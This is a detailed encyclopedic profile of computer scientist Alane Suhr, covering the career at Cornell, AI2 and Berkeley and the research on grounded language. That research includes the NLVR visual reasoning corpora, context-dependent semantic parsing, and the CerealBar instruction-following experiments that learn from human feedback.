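# Alane Suhr: Career and Research from Cornell to UC Berkeley

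## Career, awards and stated views

Alane Suhr is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where Suhr is an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences and a member of the Berkeley AI Research lab (BAIR). Suhr works on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and the work also involves a good deal of machine learning and computer vision. Most of the research concerns people and machines using language in a shared situation, such as moving around the same game board or looking at the same computer screen. As a doctoral student at Cornell University, Suhr built collections of test sentences and ran games in which people direct a program in plain English. Later papers also cover training large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

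### Basic terms

Grounded language is language whose meaning depends on something outside the text, such as an image, a database or a place where one can act. For example, a reader must see the picture to know whether "The block left of the tower is red" is true. Instruction following means turning a person's natural-language instruction into a sequence of actions.

Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formal query or program that a computer can run, such as turning a question about flights into a search of an airline's database. Suhr taught a tutorial on the subject in 2018 with Matt Gardner and three others. According to the tutorial's abstract, on the ACL Anthology's author page *Alane Suhr*, the methods are similar to those of machine translation, but a parser's output is in a formal language. Unlike a natural language, a formal language has strict rules that a designer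 can use to stop the model from producing invalid output.

The other terms come from machine learning. An agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment, such as a game or a computer, and its policy is the learned rule it uses to pick the next action. Language models have policies too. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word based on the words so far, and the program picks one of them.

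A reward is a number that measures how good a learning system's action or text was. Training makes the system more likely to repeat whatever earned high rewards. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but a chatbot's answer has no score, so developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first judge samples of the model's text, often by picking the better of two. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate new text. They then train the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. Much of Suhr's work on training concerns where the reward should come from and how detailed it should be.

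### Education and posts

Suhr earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering, with a minor in linguistics, from Ohio State University in 2016. Suhr then did a doctorate under Yoav Artzi at Cornell Tech, Cornell's campus in New York City. Artzi's lab had a strong interest in following natural-language instructions at the time. Artzi lists Dipendra Misra and Valts Blukis among its graduates, and both wrote theses on the subject, Blukis with physical robots. Suhr defended the thesis "Reasoning and Learning in Natural Language Systems" on 22 August 2022.

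By then Suhr's search for a post was over or nearly over. Suhr had given job talks at Berkeley on 8 March 2022 and at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, on 4 May. Suhr went to AI2 first and spent about a year there as a Young Investigator on Mosaic, the team that Yejin Choi led. AI2's *Allen AI Young Investigators* describes the post as a postdoctoral position of one to three years, with half the time for an AI2 project, half for the researcher's own work, and no teaching or grant writing. This arrangement helps explain why Suhr wrote some 2023 papers with the Mosaic team and at least one that continued the Cornell work with Artzi.

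Suhr most likely moved to Berkeley in 2023. Neither Suhr nor AI2 gives a start date, but Suhr defended a thesis in August 2022 and then spent about a year in Seattle, which leaves little room for any other year. The biography for *Interactive Language Agents*, a March 2025 lecture at Sonoma State University, describes Suhr as having "recently joined EECS and BAIR" (Suhr, 2025), EECS being the Berkeley department. If the 2023 date is right, "recently" here means a year or more earlier.

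### Awards

A Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and a Facebook PhD Fellowship, awarded in 2020, supported Suhr's doctorate. Facebook Research's profile, *Alane Suhr*, describes the research topic as systems that understand language in "situated, collaborative interactions", which by 2020 meant mainly the game experiments.

The biography that accompanied Suhr's job talks, in *Reasoning and Learning in Interactive Natural Language Systems* (Suhr, 2022), also lists research awards from AI2, ParlAI (Facebook's software framework for dialogue research) and Amazon Web Services, but does not identify the projects they funded. The AI2 award must be separate from the $100,000 in research funding that AI2 offers departing Young Investigators based on a proposal, since Suhr listed the award in spring 2022, before joining the institute. According to the same biography,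 Suhr was an Eminence Fellow as an undergraduate at Ohio State.

It also mentions paper awards at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its North American chapter (NAACL), but not the papers' titles. These can be inferred from Artzi's paper awards, which came from ACL in 2017 and NAACL in 2018. The only paper Suhr and Artzi published together at ACL in 2017 is *A Corpus of Natural Language for Visual Reasoning*, by Suhr, Lewis and colleagues (2017), a collection of sentences that are true or false of computer-drawn images. Suhr's only NAACL paper before 2024 is *Learning to Map Context-Dependent Sentences to Executable Formal Queries* (2018), on database questions that make sense only in light of earlier ones. The category of each award is less clear. ACL Wiki's *Best paper awards* names other winners for both conferences in those years, but the list is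 admittedly incomplete, so only the general term "paper award" is safe.

In December 2022, the KiloGram paper won the best long paper award at EMNLP, a large natural language processing conference. KiloGram is a collection of more than 1,000 tangram shapes, with people's descriptions of what each looks like, for studying abstract visual reasoning. Anya Ji led the paper, and Suhr was fourth of seven authors.

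Since then, conferences have named several of Suhr's papers "spotlights", a label given to a small share of accepted papers and a weaker distinction than a prize. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, chose two in 2023. Suhr and Artzi wrote one, on learning from users' feedback during a game. Zeqiu Wu and Yushi Hu led the other, on Fine-Grained RLHF, a form of RLHF in which people mark particular errors in a text. In 2024, ICLR chose another, led by Yanai Elazar.

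### Collaborators

In this field, a paper's first author has normally done most of the work, and the last author is normally the senior researcher who supervised it. By this convention, the author order on Suhr's papers shows a change in role.

Artzi is by far Suhr's most frequent co-author, with ten shared entries in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers. Between 2017 and 2020 Suhr was first author of six research papers there, and Artzi was last author of five. Mike Lewis and James Yeh joined them for the 2017 visual reasoning corpus, and Srinivasan Iyer for the 2018 paper on database questions. The two large projects of 2019, a second visual reasoning corpus and the collaborative game CerealBar, had more authors, including undergraduates such as Stephanie Zhou and Claudia Yan. Suhr wrote the remaining paper, on semantic parsing across databases, with Ming-Wei Chang, Peter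 Shaw and Kenton Lee in 2020.

Towards the end of Suhr's doctorate, other researchers began to lead papers that Suhr co-wrote. Noriyuki Kojima, another of Artzi's doctoral students, was first author of a 2021 paper on generating instructions, and Anna Effenberger, then an undergraduate, led a study of how players' language changes over time. Suhr was listed second to last on both, before Artzi.

Choi was Suhr's main collaborator at AI2, and they share three Anthology papers. Melanie Sclar led one, on tracking what each character in a story believes, with Yulia Tsvetkov as last author. Alisa Liu led another, a nine-author paper on ambiguous sentences, with Noah Smith, Alexander Koller and Swabha Swayamdipta among the co-authors. Wenting Zhao led the third, a 2024 paper on explaining unlikely events, with Suhr as last author.

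Suhr's first Berkeley papers follow the usual pattern of a new lab, and Suhr was last author of two in 2024. One, with Zineng Tang and Lingjun Mao, is about how two agents refer to objects that they see from different positions. The other, with Josh Barua, Sanjay Subramanian and Kayo Yin, is about choosing the right word in translation. Jiayi Pan led a 2025 paper on "adaptive parallel reasoning" in language models. Ji, who led KiloGram as a research assistant in Artzi's lab at Cornell, moved to Berkeley for a doctorate and is second author of a 2026 study with Suhr, Meng Chen, Amy Pavel and others on whether AI systems can coach people in using software. Some recent work is further from Suhr's main interests, such as a 2026 paper on the scripts in which speech recognition systems write their output, where Suhr is seventh of eleven authors.

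### The case for learning from interaction

Suhr's fullest public statement of a research position is the abstract of the 2022 job talk. In it, Suhr argues that robots and databases are hard for non-experts to operate, and that systems that understand ordinary language in context would let more people use them. Such systems are difficult to build because the meaning of a sentence like "Now the other one" depends on the earlier exchange between user and system and on their surroundings.

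The standard training method at the time was supervised learning, in which researchers collect a fixed set of examples with correct answers and train the system to reproduce those answers. Suhr called learning from such static data "both challenging and ineffective" for interactive systems, because the user and the system affect each other over time.

Suhr's game experiments show the effect at two scales. Within a single game, a system that misreads one instruction ends up in the wrong place, so the next instruction, which assumes it is in the right place, makes less sense. A collection of correctly executed instructions has few examples of how to recover from such mistakes. Over many games, users learn what the system can manage, reword their requests, or do some jobs themselves. Recordings therefore become outdated, since they show how people spoke to an earlier system or to another person.

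The second half of the argument is that this problem is also useful, because people's reactions to a system carry information. That information can be explicit, as when a user says that an action was wrong, or implicit. If a system tells a person to go to one spot and the person goes to another, the instruction was probably unclear. Suhr concluded that systems could keep learning from such signals after deployment "without additional annotation effort", meaning without paying people to label examples.

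The first half of this argument is stronger because it describes a mismatch that anyone can observe in a running system. The claim about effort needs more conditions. Feedback is free only once a system is good enough that people want to use it. Until then, somebody has to recruit users and usually pay them. The feedback is also noisy, since a person who walks to the wrong spot may have misread a good instruction. The proposal therefore depends on whether a system can learn more from plentiful, unreliable reactions than from fewer careful labels, which only experiments with real users can determine.

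In the job talk, Suhr objected to fixed examples as the main way of teaching a system that has to deal with people, but not to collecting data. A few months earlier, in November 2021, Suhr had been first author of a conference tutorial on crowdsourcing, which means collecting data by paying many non-expert workers online to write, judge or play games. The complaint in its abstract was that researchers relied on habit and personal experience when they designed such work. Suhr has continued to build datasets since.

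In a March 2025 lecture at Sonoma State, Suhr still spoke of improving agents through interaction with human users, but also of better automatic evaluations, which can improve an agent without demonstrations or human annotation. This added a second source of feedback to Suhr's 2022 position. Automatic evaluations are inexpensive and can be repeated indefinitely, but users' reactions are valuable because they come from the person the system is supposed to serve, and automatic evaluations lack that advantage.

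### Language first, technology second

Suhr's homepage, as of mid-2026, describes the research as the study of language and its use "through a computational lens", especially where several parties act together in one place. Suhr is most excited by finding computational analogies to the use and structure of language, or even to the processes that underlie them. The homepage mentions language technology last, as something the work "often intersects" with in practice. The job talk, by contrast, began with robots and databases that people cannot operate.

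Audience may explain part of this, since a hiring committee in computer science wants to hear about systems. But Suhr's calendar shows the same pattern. For the two years from March 2024, it lists talks to linguists at Ohio State, language scientists at Saarland University and psychologists at Berkeley, as well as talks at Apple and at workshops on agents that operate computers. The workshops Suhr has helped organise are similarly mixed, covering learning from interaction in 2022, theory of mind (reasoning about what others know and believe) in 2023, language in games in 2024, and pragmatics (the study of how context shapes what speakers mean) in 2025.

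Suhr states no position on AI risk or AI governance on the homepage. It lists an October 2025 workshop in Montreal on the capabilities and safety of agents, but does not include what Suhr said there. The closest thing to a public warning is a comment on reliability in the Sonoma State abstract, where Suhr wrote that anyone who applies LLMs to real problems should be aware of their "fundamental limitations". As an example, Suhr cited the finding, made with colleagues, that LLMs can be extremely sensitive to arbitrary choices in prompt formatting, such as which character separates the parts of a prompt or how multiple-choice options are labelled.

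## Tests built from human-written language

In most of Suhr's early papers, people write sentences, other people settle the right response to each, and researchers score models against those answers. The hard part was getting sentences that need some reasoning. *Visual Reasoning with Natural Language* (Zhou, Suhr and Artzi, 2017) gives the example of a household robot that has to put a sweatshirt on a shelf while keeping the stacks there evenly distributed and the same colour. The robot must treat each stack as a set and then compare the sets. VQA, a widely used collection of questions about images, had little language like this, and only about 12% of its questions involved an exact count.

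### Two visual reasoning corpora

NLVR (Natural Language Visual Reasoning) pairs statements with computer-drawn images, and a model must decide whether each statement is true of its image. Every image has three boxes, each with one to eight triangles, squares or circles in a few colours and sizes.

To collect the statements, Suhr and colleagues showed a worker four images and asked for one sentence that was true of images A and B but false of C and D. A program had made C by reshuffling A's objects among the boxes, and D by reshuffling B's. "There is a blue triangle" would not work, because if A has a blue triangle, so does C. The worker had to describe how the objects were arranged, as in "there is exactly one black triangle not touching the edge".

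The rules also barred any mention of the boxes' order, so rearranging the boxes doesn't change whether a statement is true. Three boxes have six possible orders, and the team used all six to turn 15,374 checked pairs into 92,244 examples. The language is less varied than the larger number suggests. Ten workers wrote NLVR's 3,962 different sentences, which have a vocabulary of 262 words.

NLVR2 uses photographs. Suhr and Stephanie Zhou contributed equally to its paper, *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which appeared at ACL in 2019. Because the objects in a photograph can't be rearranged, the researchers looked for photographs that were already alike. They searched Google Images for phrases such as "two acorns", gathered similar results, and paid workers to remove poor images and mark dull ones. A writer then saw eight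 related photographs in four random pairs, chose two pairs, and wrote a sentence that was true of those and false of the other two. The corpus has 107,292 examples and 29,680 different sentences, with a vocabulary of 7,457 words.

In one example, the sentence is true if the left photograph has twice as many dogs as the right and at least two dogs across both photographs are standing. A model has to count the dogs on each side, compare the two numbers, and count the standing dogs in both photographs. Recognising the objects is not enough. With four dogs on the left, two on the right and three of the six standing, the sentence is true, but a fifth dog on the left would make it false.

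The team also checked by hand which kinds of meaning appeared in 800 sentences from NLVR2 and 200 each from NLVR and the photograph part of VQA.

| Share of sentences with | VQA | NLVR | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact number | 11.5% | 66% | 41.1% |
| A range or limit ("at least two") | 1% | 16% | 23.6% |
| "Every", "all" or similar | 1% | 7.5% | 16.8% |
| A spatial relation | 42.5% | 66% | 49% |
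| A comparison ("more than") | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Negation | 1% | 9.5% | 9.6% |

The writing task clearly elicited counting, but it was less successful at eliciting comparison, even though the team called it "compare-and-contrast." In a smaller sample of 200 NLVR2 sentences, only 6% compared one photograph with the other, while 39.5% stated something about the pair as a whole. Writers had to compare pairs to come up with a sentence, but they often wrote one that made no comparison.

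### Getting workers to write harder sentences

In NLVR, the program that drew the images blocked the easiest sentences. NLVR2 used photographs, and a writer could often just name an object that appeared only in the chosen pairs, so the team relied on training and pay to discourage this. Writers first had to pass a qualification test on the guidelines, which discouraged opinions, remarks about printed text and sentences that said only that one object was present. After each round, the team read twenty sentences from each writer. If at least 75% of these followed the guidelines, the writer earned a bonus on every sentence from that round. If 50% to 75% did, the bonus was slightly smaller. New writers could take only a limited number of tasks until they reached 75%.

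About 13% of the sentences still broke the guidelines, mostly by naming an object missing from the other pairs. Suhr and colleagues argue that this is a limited problem, because such a sentence usually includes other conditions that a model must check before it can answer "true". But some of the "false" cases become easy, because a model only has to notice that the object is missing. The whole collection cost $19,133, or 65 cents per sentence, less than half the per-sentence cost of NLVR.

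Suhr's 2021 crowdsourcing tutorial covered this sort of detail. According to its abstract, on the Anthology page *Alane Suhr*, the presenters went through case studies in which workers wrote original text, focusing on parts of the process that conference talks usually skip.

### Scores at release and since

Models did badly on both tests at first. On NLVR, the best system working from the images scored 66.1% on the public test set and 62.0% on an unreleased one, where always answering "true" scored 55.4%. People scored about 95%. On NLVR2's unreleased test set, the best system scored 53.5%, against 51.4% for always answering "true" and 96.1% for people. Some of the neural networks learned their training examples almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new ones.

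A high score on such a test means little if a model can find the answer without using both the words and the pictures. The words alone don't help in NLVR2, because nearly every sentence appears with some pairs that make it true and others that make it false. The photographs alone may help, because writers chose which pairs to make true. Suhr and Artzi (2019), in *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis*, checked the 33,866 photograph pairs that appear twice in the training data. They found that 62.8% had the same label both times, compared with the 50% expected if labels were random.

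Suhr and Artzi calculated that a model that ignored the sentences could score at most 83.5% on the development set, the portion researchers use while building a system. This limit is very pessimistic because it assumes that the model already knows the most common label for every pair of photographs, which is the right answer for any pair that appears only once. A model trained on the photographs alone had scored 51.9% on the test sets. Suhr and Artzi also retested two leading systems on pairs that appear once with a true sentence and once with a false one, so the photographs alone can't indicate the answer. Neither system's score fell by more than 1.4 points. One of the systems, LXMERT, had already scored 76.2% on the full unreleased test set in 2019, so most of that early progress did not come from guessing labels from the photographs.

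*Image as a Foreign Language* (2022) reports that BEiT-3 was the first model to pass 90%, after its developers trained it further on NLVR2. General-purpose models now come fairly close. *Looking Back and Forth* (2026) lists a score of 79.85% for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In *Visual Tokens on Demand*, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured 86.5% on the public test set for Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and smaller model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The answers to the public test set have been online for years, so recent models may have seen some of them in training. Even allowing for that, a small open model can now do most of a task on which every system in the original paper scored close to chance.

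### Sentences that depend on earlier ones

Each NLVR sentence can be understood without any other sentence. In 2018 Suhr was first author of two papers on language in which sentences depend on other sentences for their meaning.

The first used ATIS, a collection of conversations in which people plan flights by querying a database. Suppose a user asks for Monday flights from Boston to Denver, and a semantic parser produces a query with the conditions `from = Boston AND to = Denver AND day = Monday`. The user then asks, "Which of those leave before noon?" This question doesn't mention the cities or the day, so a parser that reads it alone would produce a query for every flight before noon. The correct query repeats the three earlier conditions and adds `departure < 12:00`.

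Suhr's model carries the earlier turn forward in two ways. It keeps a numerical summary of the whole conversation, updated after every turn, which helps it identify what "those" refers to. It can also copy a stretch of an earlier query into the new one, so here it could copy all three conditions at once and generate only the new condition. But if the first query had the wrong city, copying may repeat the mistake in the second.

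The other 2018 paper, by Suhr and Artzi, was about sequences of instructions that refer back to each other and change the state of the world. After "pour the last beaker into the first", "now empty it" depends on both the previous sentence and where the liquid is now. The training data included the starting state and the intended final state, but not the actions in between.

Their learning algorithm, SESTRA, lets the model try actions and gives it a reward after each step. A goal state is enough to produce such rewards. In a lecture at the University of Washington, Suhr (2023), in *Language Grounding*, gives the example of rewarding an agent for getting closer to the goal. SESTRA then maximises the immediate expected reward. For a situation s, this is

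Σₐ π(a | s) R(s, a),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking it. If three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of −1, 0 and +1, the expected reward is −0.3. Training raises this number by moving probability from the first action to the third.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts rewards that come later, which makes it hard to tell which of many actions led to a reward. SESTRA avoids that problem by counting only the immediate reward for each action. However, a useful action, such as moving an object out of the way, can then seem worthless if its benefit comes only later. Even so, on SCONE, a set of tasks with sequential instructions in several small simulated worlds, SESTRA's accuracy was 9.8 to 25.3 percentage points higher than that of earlier approaches, which first translated the instructions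 into high-level logical representations.

### Databases the system has never seen

A parser trained on flight questions may learn little more than how people ask about flights, so by 2020 researchers were testing parsers on databases not used in training. Spider, a popular benchmark of this kind, tests how well a system translates questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

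In a 2020 paper, Suhr and three co-authors examined whether success on Spider carried over to other data. They took eight older datasets, which researchers normally used to train and test a system on the same subject, and used them only for testing. Their own system did well on Spider but poorly on the older datasets.

The paper's abstract, given on *Alane Suhr*, identifies variation in how databases are organised and in how people talk about a particular subject. For example, a traveller may ask for a "red-eye", which a system has to translate into a condition on departure times even if no column has that name. Spider's test databases were "unseen" in that they were new to the system, but a benchmark's questions can share a style that a system learns along with the task. The paper's remedy was more varied data for both training and testing.

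### Ambiguity and belief

The visual corpora depend on every sentence having one right answer. The team building NLVR2 dropped 8.5% of examples because the person checking them disagreed with the writer. Some of these disagreements were presumably mistakes, but others may have come from sentences with two reasonable readings.

AmbiEnt, the benchmark from Alisa Liu's 2023 paper (Suhr was fourth author), collects ambiguous sentences. It has 1,645 examples annotated by linguists, and it detects ambiguity through entailment, where the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. For example, "The teacher did not leave because of the noise" can mean that the noise made the teacher stay, which makes "The teacher left" false, or that the teacher left for some other reason, which makes it true. Since the two readings give opposite answers, the first sentence must be ambiguous in a way that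 matters.

In one test, models wrote out the possible meanings. Crowdworkers judged the rewrites by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, correct only 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the rewrites in the dataset. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score doesn't indicate how well current systems would do. The 90% still shows roughly how well careful human work does with the same judges. The team also trained a model to allow for several readings and used it to flag political claims that were misleading because they were ambiguous.

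SymbolicToM, the method in Melanie Sclar's 2023 paper (Suhr was again fourth author), is for answering questions about stories in which characters believe different things. If Maya leaves her keys in a drawer and Tom moves them to a shelf while she is out, she will look in the drawer, though a reader who knows the whole story may be tempted to answer "the shelf." SymbolicToM keeps a separate graph of what each character believes, along with graphs of what each thinks the others believe. Maya's graph still has the keys in the drawer because she didn't see Tom move them. The method works alongside an existing language model when the model answers a question, and it requires no retraining.

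It greatly improved existing models' scores on ToMi, a standard set of such stories, and held up better on unfamiliar stories than models trained specifically for the task. Sclar and colleagues also claimed more broadly that simply making models larger would not give them theory of mind. The experiments do not establish this, because they show only that models available in 2023 lacked a skill and that explicit graphs supplied it. A larger model might still learn the skill. Newer models cannot easily settle the question, since developers have changed their training methods as well as their size. High scores on ToMi would also be weak evidence, because Sclar and colleagues found accidental patterns in existing theory-of-mind tests that a model could exploit. A fair test would need new stories and models that differ only in size.

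### What recorded sentences leave out

In all of these tests, people write the sentences before the model runs and never see its answers. If the flight parser returned the wrong flights, a real traveller would probably repeat or correct the request, but the recorded traveller goes on to ask which ones leave before noon. The score for that second question therefore shows how well a parser continues somebody else's conversation, which may have gone better or worse than its own would.

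Because users adjust to a system, its score on a fixed test can also be a poor measure of how useful it is. A system that does poorly on NLVR's complicated sentences may still get a lot done when its users keep to short, simple instructions. Another may score well but confuse its users in ways that checking its answers would not reveal.

*lilGym* (2022) turned NLVR into an interactive task in which an agent manipulates the drawings and earns rewards. This was possible because NLVR stores a full description of every object in each image. But the sentences are still the ones that workers wrote in 2017, and nobody rewords them when the agent gets something wrong. To study how people respond to a system's mistakes, Suhr needed the person giving instructions to be present while the system carried them out, as in the game CerealBar.

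## Experiments with live human partners

In CerealBar, two players, a leader and a follower, move around a shared 3D map and collect cards. They score a point when they select three cards that all differ in colour, shape and number of symbols. The leader sees the whole map, while the follower sees only what is ahead but can take ten steps per turn to the leader's five. The leader types instructions for the follower, who carries them out but can't reply.

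*Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (Suhr, Yan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game to study users who both instruct a system and act alongside it. For example, a leader may fetch a nearby card that is hard to describe and send the follower to a distant one that is easy to describe.

### Recovering from earlier errors

The team paid pairs of people to play 1,526 games and kept 1,202, which contain 23,979 instructions. They dropped games in which the follower completed no instructions or seemed not to have followed them properly.

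The recordings rarely show how to recover from a mistake. An agent told to "go to the pond" might stop short of it, facing the wrong way. The next instruction, "turn left and take the green star", would then lead it away from the star.

Suhr and colleagues generated the missing examples automatically. During training, they ran the current agent on each instruction. Whenever it picked the right cards but ended in the wrong position, a program computed the shortest path from there to the correct result of the next instruction and added this path to the training examples. Many of these paths don't match the words of the instruction, so the team also trained the model to tell them apart from ordinary cases. Without that step, the extra examples didn't help. The method doesn't cover cases where the agent picks the wrong card, since later instructions may then refer to a situation that no longer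 exists.

Errors also make scoring difficult. When the best model played recorded games from the beginning, early mistakes made 82% of the instructions impossible to follow. The team therefore ran the agent from each instruction to the end of the game, so a game with three instructions gave three tests. On this measure, recovery training raised the share of available points earned from 16.5% to 18.1%. Testing each instruction separately would have missed this gain, because the share of single instructions that left the right cards selected fell slightly, from 59.4% to 58.2%.

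### How leaders adjust

In live games, leaders scored an average of 6.2 points with the agent and 12.7 with a human follower. They were not told which they had. On recorded test games, the agent scored 0.62 points, while replaying the original follower's moves scored 6.66. The agent thus reached about a tenth of the human score with a recorded leader and about half with a live one. The two sets of games are not identical, but much of the difference is probably because live leaders could see and work around mistakes.

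They did so partly by simplifying their language. Instructions to the agent averaged 8.5 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and used 578 different words, compared with 12.3 tokens and 1,037 words for human followers. Leaders could easily tell the agent from a human follower, and found it frustrating. Unlike human followers, the 2019 agent could see the whole map, and at least one leader exploited this by writing only simple references to cards.

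*CB2* (Sharf, Gul and Artzi, 2023) rebuilt the game for other researchers and tested a new agent with only a partial view. The agent scored 3.15 points with human leaders, while human followers scored 6.69. The rules differ from those used in 2019, so the scores aren't comparable, but the agent again scored about half as much as humans.

When both players were human, leaders' language grew more complex with experience. In *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following*, Effenberger, Yan and colleagues (2021) sorted 795 of the recorded games by date into ten groups. From the first group to the last, the average score rose from 3.8 to 12.3, the average instruction grew from 11.9 to 14.1 tokens, and the vocabulary grew from 752 to 1,070 words. Earlier studies had found the opposite in reference games, where one person describes an item for another to pick out and the descriptions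 get shorter as the partners develop shared names. A description in a reference game only has to identify an item, whereas a CerealBar leader can ask a skilled follower to do more per instruction. Leaders did this, and the number of instructions per card fell from 0.88 to 0.78. The study is observational, so it can't separate the effect of better followers from that of leaders' own practice.

### Learning from how people follow

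In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021), Kojima, Suhr and Artzi reversed the roles, so that the system led and a person followed. A fixed planning program chose the follower's route, and a language model described it in English. After each instruction, the person said whether it had been correct and grammatical. If the person said yes to both but had taken a different route from the planned one, the researchers paired the instruction with the route taken and used it as a correct example, since the instruction still described that route. If either answer was no, the instruction became a negative example. Over 14 rounds of play and retraining, with 27,031 instructions, the share of tasks that people completed as planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. However, the system's vocabulary shrank, and it more often left out landmarks that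 the follower needed. One possible reason is that it trained increasingly on its own sentences. Another is that people sometimes found the card by searching, and the system could not distinguish this from following a clear instruction.

### Learning from button presses

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) returned the person to the leader's role and added buttons for positive and negative feedback, which the leader could press at any time while watching the follower move. A "reboot" button stopped a bad execution, cleared any waiting instructions and counted as negative feedback.

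A press doesn't specify which action it is about, and people take time to react. The researchers therefore subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of each press and assigned it to the action under way at that moment. If action i starts at time tᵢ, a press at time w belongs to it when

tᵢ < w − 0.2 ≤ tᵢ₊₁.

Positive presses count as +1 and negative ones as −1. The action's reward is the sign of their sum, and an action gets no reward if there are no presses or if they cancel out. In this invented timeline, the follower turns the wrong way and then corrects itself:

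| Action | Starts | Presses | Corrected time | Reward | After propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forward | 0.0 s | + at 0.6 s | 0.4 s | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Turn left | 1.0 s | none | – | none | −1 |
| 3. Forward | 2.0 s | − at 3.1 s | 2.9 s | −1 | −1 |
| 4. Turn right | 3.0 s | + at 3.5 s, − at 3.9 s | 3.3 s, 3.7 s | none | +1 |
| 5. Forward | 4.0 s | + at 4.8 s | 4.6 s | +1 | +1 |

The leader pressed the negative button after action 4 had begun, but the correction assigns the press to action 3.

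The last column shows the effect of propagation. An action with no reward takes the reward of the next action that has one, up to eight actions later. This makes sense because a leader may not know that a turn was wrong until the follower has taken another step. The rule has a few exceptions. For example, a negative reward never spreads backwards from the action that ends an instruction. Propagation raised the share of actions with a reward from 63.1% to 82.2%. In a hand check of 100 instructions, about 7% of rewards were wrong, no more than before propagation.

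After each round of games, Suhr and Artzi trained a new policy from scratch on a set of human games and all the feedback so far. For an instruction x, the agent's view o, and an action a with reward r, the update is

c · r · ∇ log π(a | x, o; θ).

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes action a more likely. A positive reward moves the policy in that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way. The weight c is

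c = min(1, π(a | x, o; θ) / π(a | x, o; θ_old)),

which is the action's probability under the policy now in training, divided by its probability under the policy that took it, with a maximum of 1. For moves from the human games, r and c are both 1.

The weight keeps negative examples from dominating training. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so without a weight, training would push harder and harder against actions that the policy had almost stopped taking. Suppose the agent made a wrong turn that had a probability of 0.4. Once training has reduced this to 0.1, the weight is 0.25, and it keeps shrinking with the probability. If a rewarded action rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the ratio is 2, but the weight is capped at 1 to keep the policy from overfitting to that example.

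Like SESTRA, the method considers only immediate rewards, which makes it a contextual bandit approach. Suhr and Artzi chose it because it can learn from relatively few interactions, each of which cost money.

### Eleven rounds with paid players

The main experiment ran for 11 rounds, included 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, and cost $15,944. Workers judged a sample of 800 instructions per round, and the researchers counted every rebooted instruction as a failure. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, and the average score rose from 3.3 to 5.3 points. Leaders agreed that the follower had completed all its tasks in 27.7% of games in the first round and 59.8% in the last.

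Progress began to level off after round six. Suhr and Artzi suspected that the model had reached its limit, since they had kept close to the 2019 design and used no pretrained language model. They didn't test a stronger model, so the slowdown may also have come from the feedback becoming less useful for training.

The 108 players were also unlike ordinary users. All had passed a tutorial and a quiz, and they earned an average of $21.85 an hour. Players in the expert group earned a 50% higher bonus, and to stay in the group they had to give feedback on at least 75% of instructions. In the 2022 job talk, Suhr had argued that deployed systems could learn without extra annotation effort, but these players were partly paid to give feedback, and how often unpaid users would do so is unknown.

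Signals that take people no extra effort may be enough for some tasks. In one version of their experiment, Kojima and colleagues ignored people's answers to the two questions and trained the system only on whether people completed the task. The completion rate was about as high as when it used the answers. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) reports that a model could also improve over a long deployment by learning from implicit feedback in its interactions with people, with no annotation.

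### Separating learning from user adaptation

An agent's accuracy can rise without any learning if its users get better at instructing it. To measure this effect, Suhr and Artzi deployed the first and last agents together at the end of the experiment, assigning them to players at random without identifying them. The first agent scored 70.4%, up from 66.7% when it was new, and the last scored 83.6%. Since the first agent hadn't changed, its 3.7-point rise came from its users and accounts for roughly a fifth of the total improvement. The 13.2-point gap between the two agents is the better estimate of the effect of training.

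Even that gap may partly reflect adaptation by the players, who had just spent many rounds with the later agents and may have picked up habits that suited those agents. Recorded instructions provide a check because their wording is fixed. On a strict score that gives full credit only for the right cards and the right stopping place, the agents improved from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4. The training therefore produced a real gain, though these instructions came from games between people and were probably harder than those the agent usually received.

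Players also asked for one card at a time more often. Instructions for a single card rose from 81.5% to 88.7% of the total, while those for several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. Experienced leaders with human followers had instead put more into each instruction. With the agent, asking for one card at a time was safer because a mistake on the first of several cards could spoil the rest.

Such caution can hide progress. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), on experiments with interactive language models, notes that a new model may improve at tasks that users have learned to avoid, and that the improvement may not show until they try those tasks again. It describes a standard remedy of discarding the first part of an experiment, while users adjust. In CerealBar, if an agent had become good at fetching three cards, there would have been few chances to observe it.

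User adaptation doesn't always affect the results. When Kojima and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison, their original system completed 44.8% of tasks at the start and 45.1% at the end. Their users followed instructions instead of writing them, which may have left less room to adjust.

### Negative feedback, weak agents and demonstrations

In a second experiment, Suhr and Artzi compared five versions of the method, with 200 games per version in each round. Propagation gave 80.3% accuracy in round three, compared with 78.1% for the simpler version without it, which soon caught up.

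Negative feedback mattered more. By round four, a version trained without it had fallen behind the full method, with 76.8% accuracy versus 81.0%. Players could still press the negative button with that version, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an interface allowed only positive feedback.

A version that started with about a quarter of the human demonstrations improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds. An agent can therefore start out weak and still learn, but its first users have a poor experience. Players rated only 2% of this version's first-round games positively.

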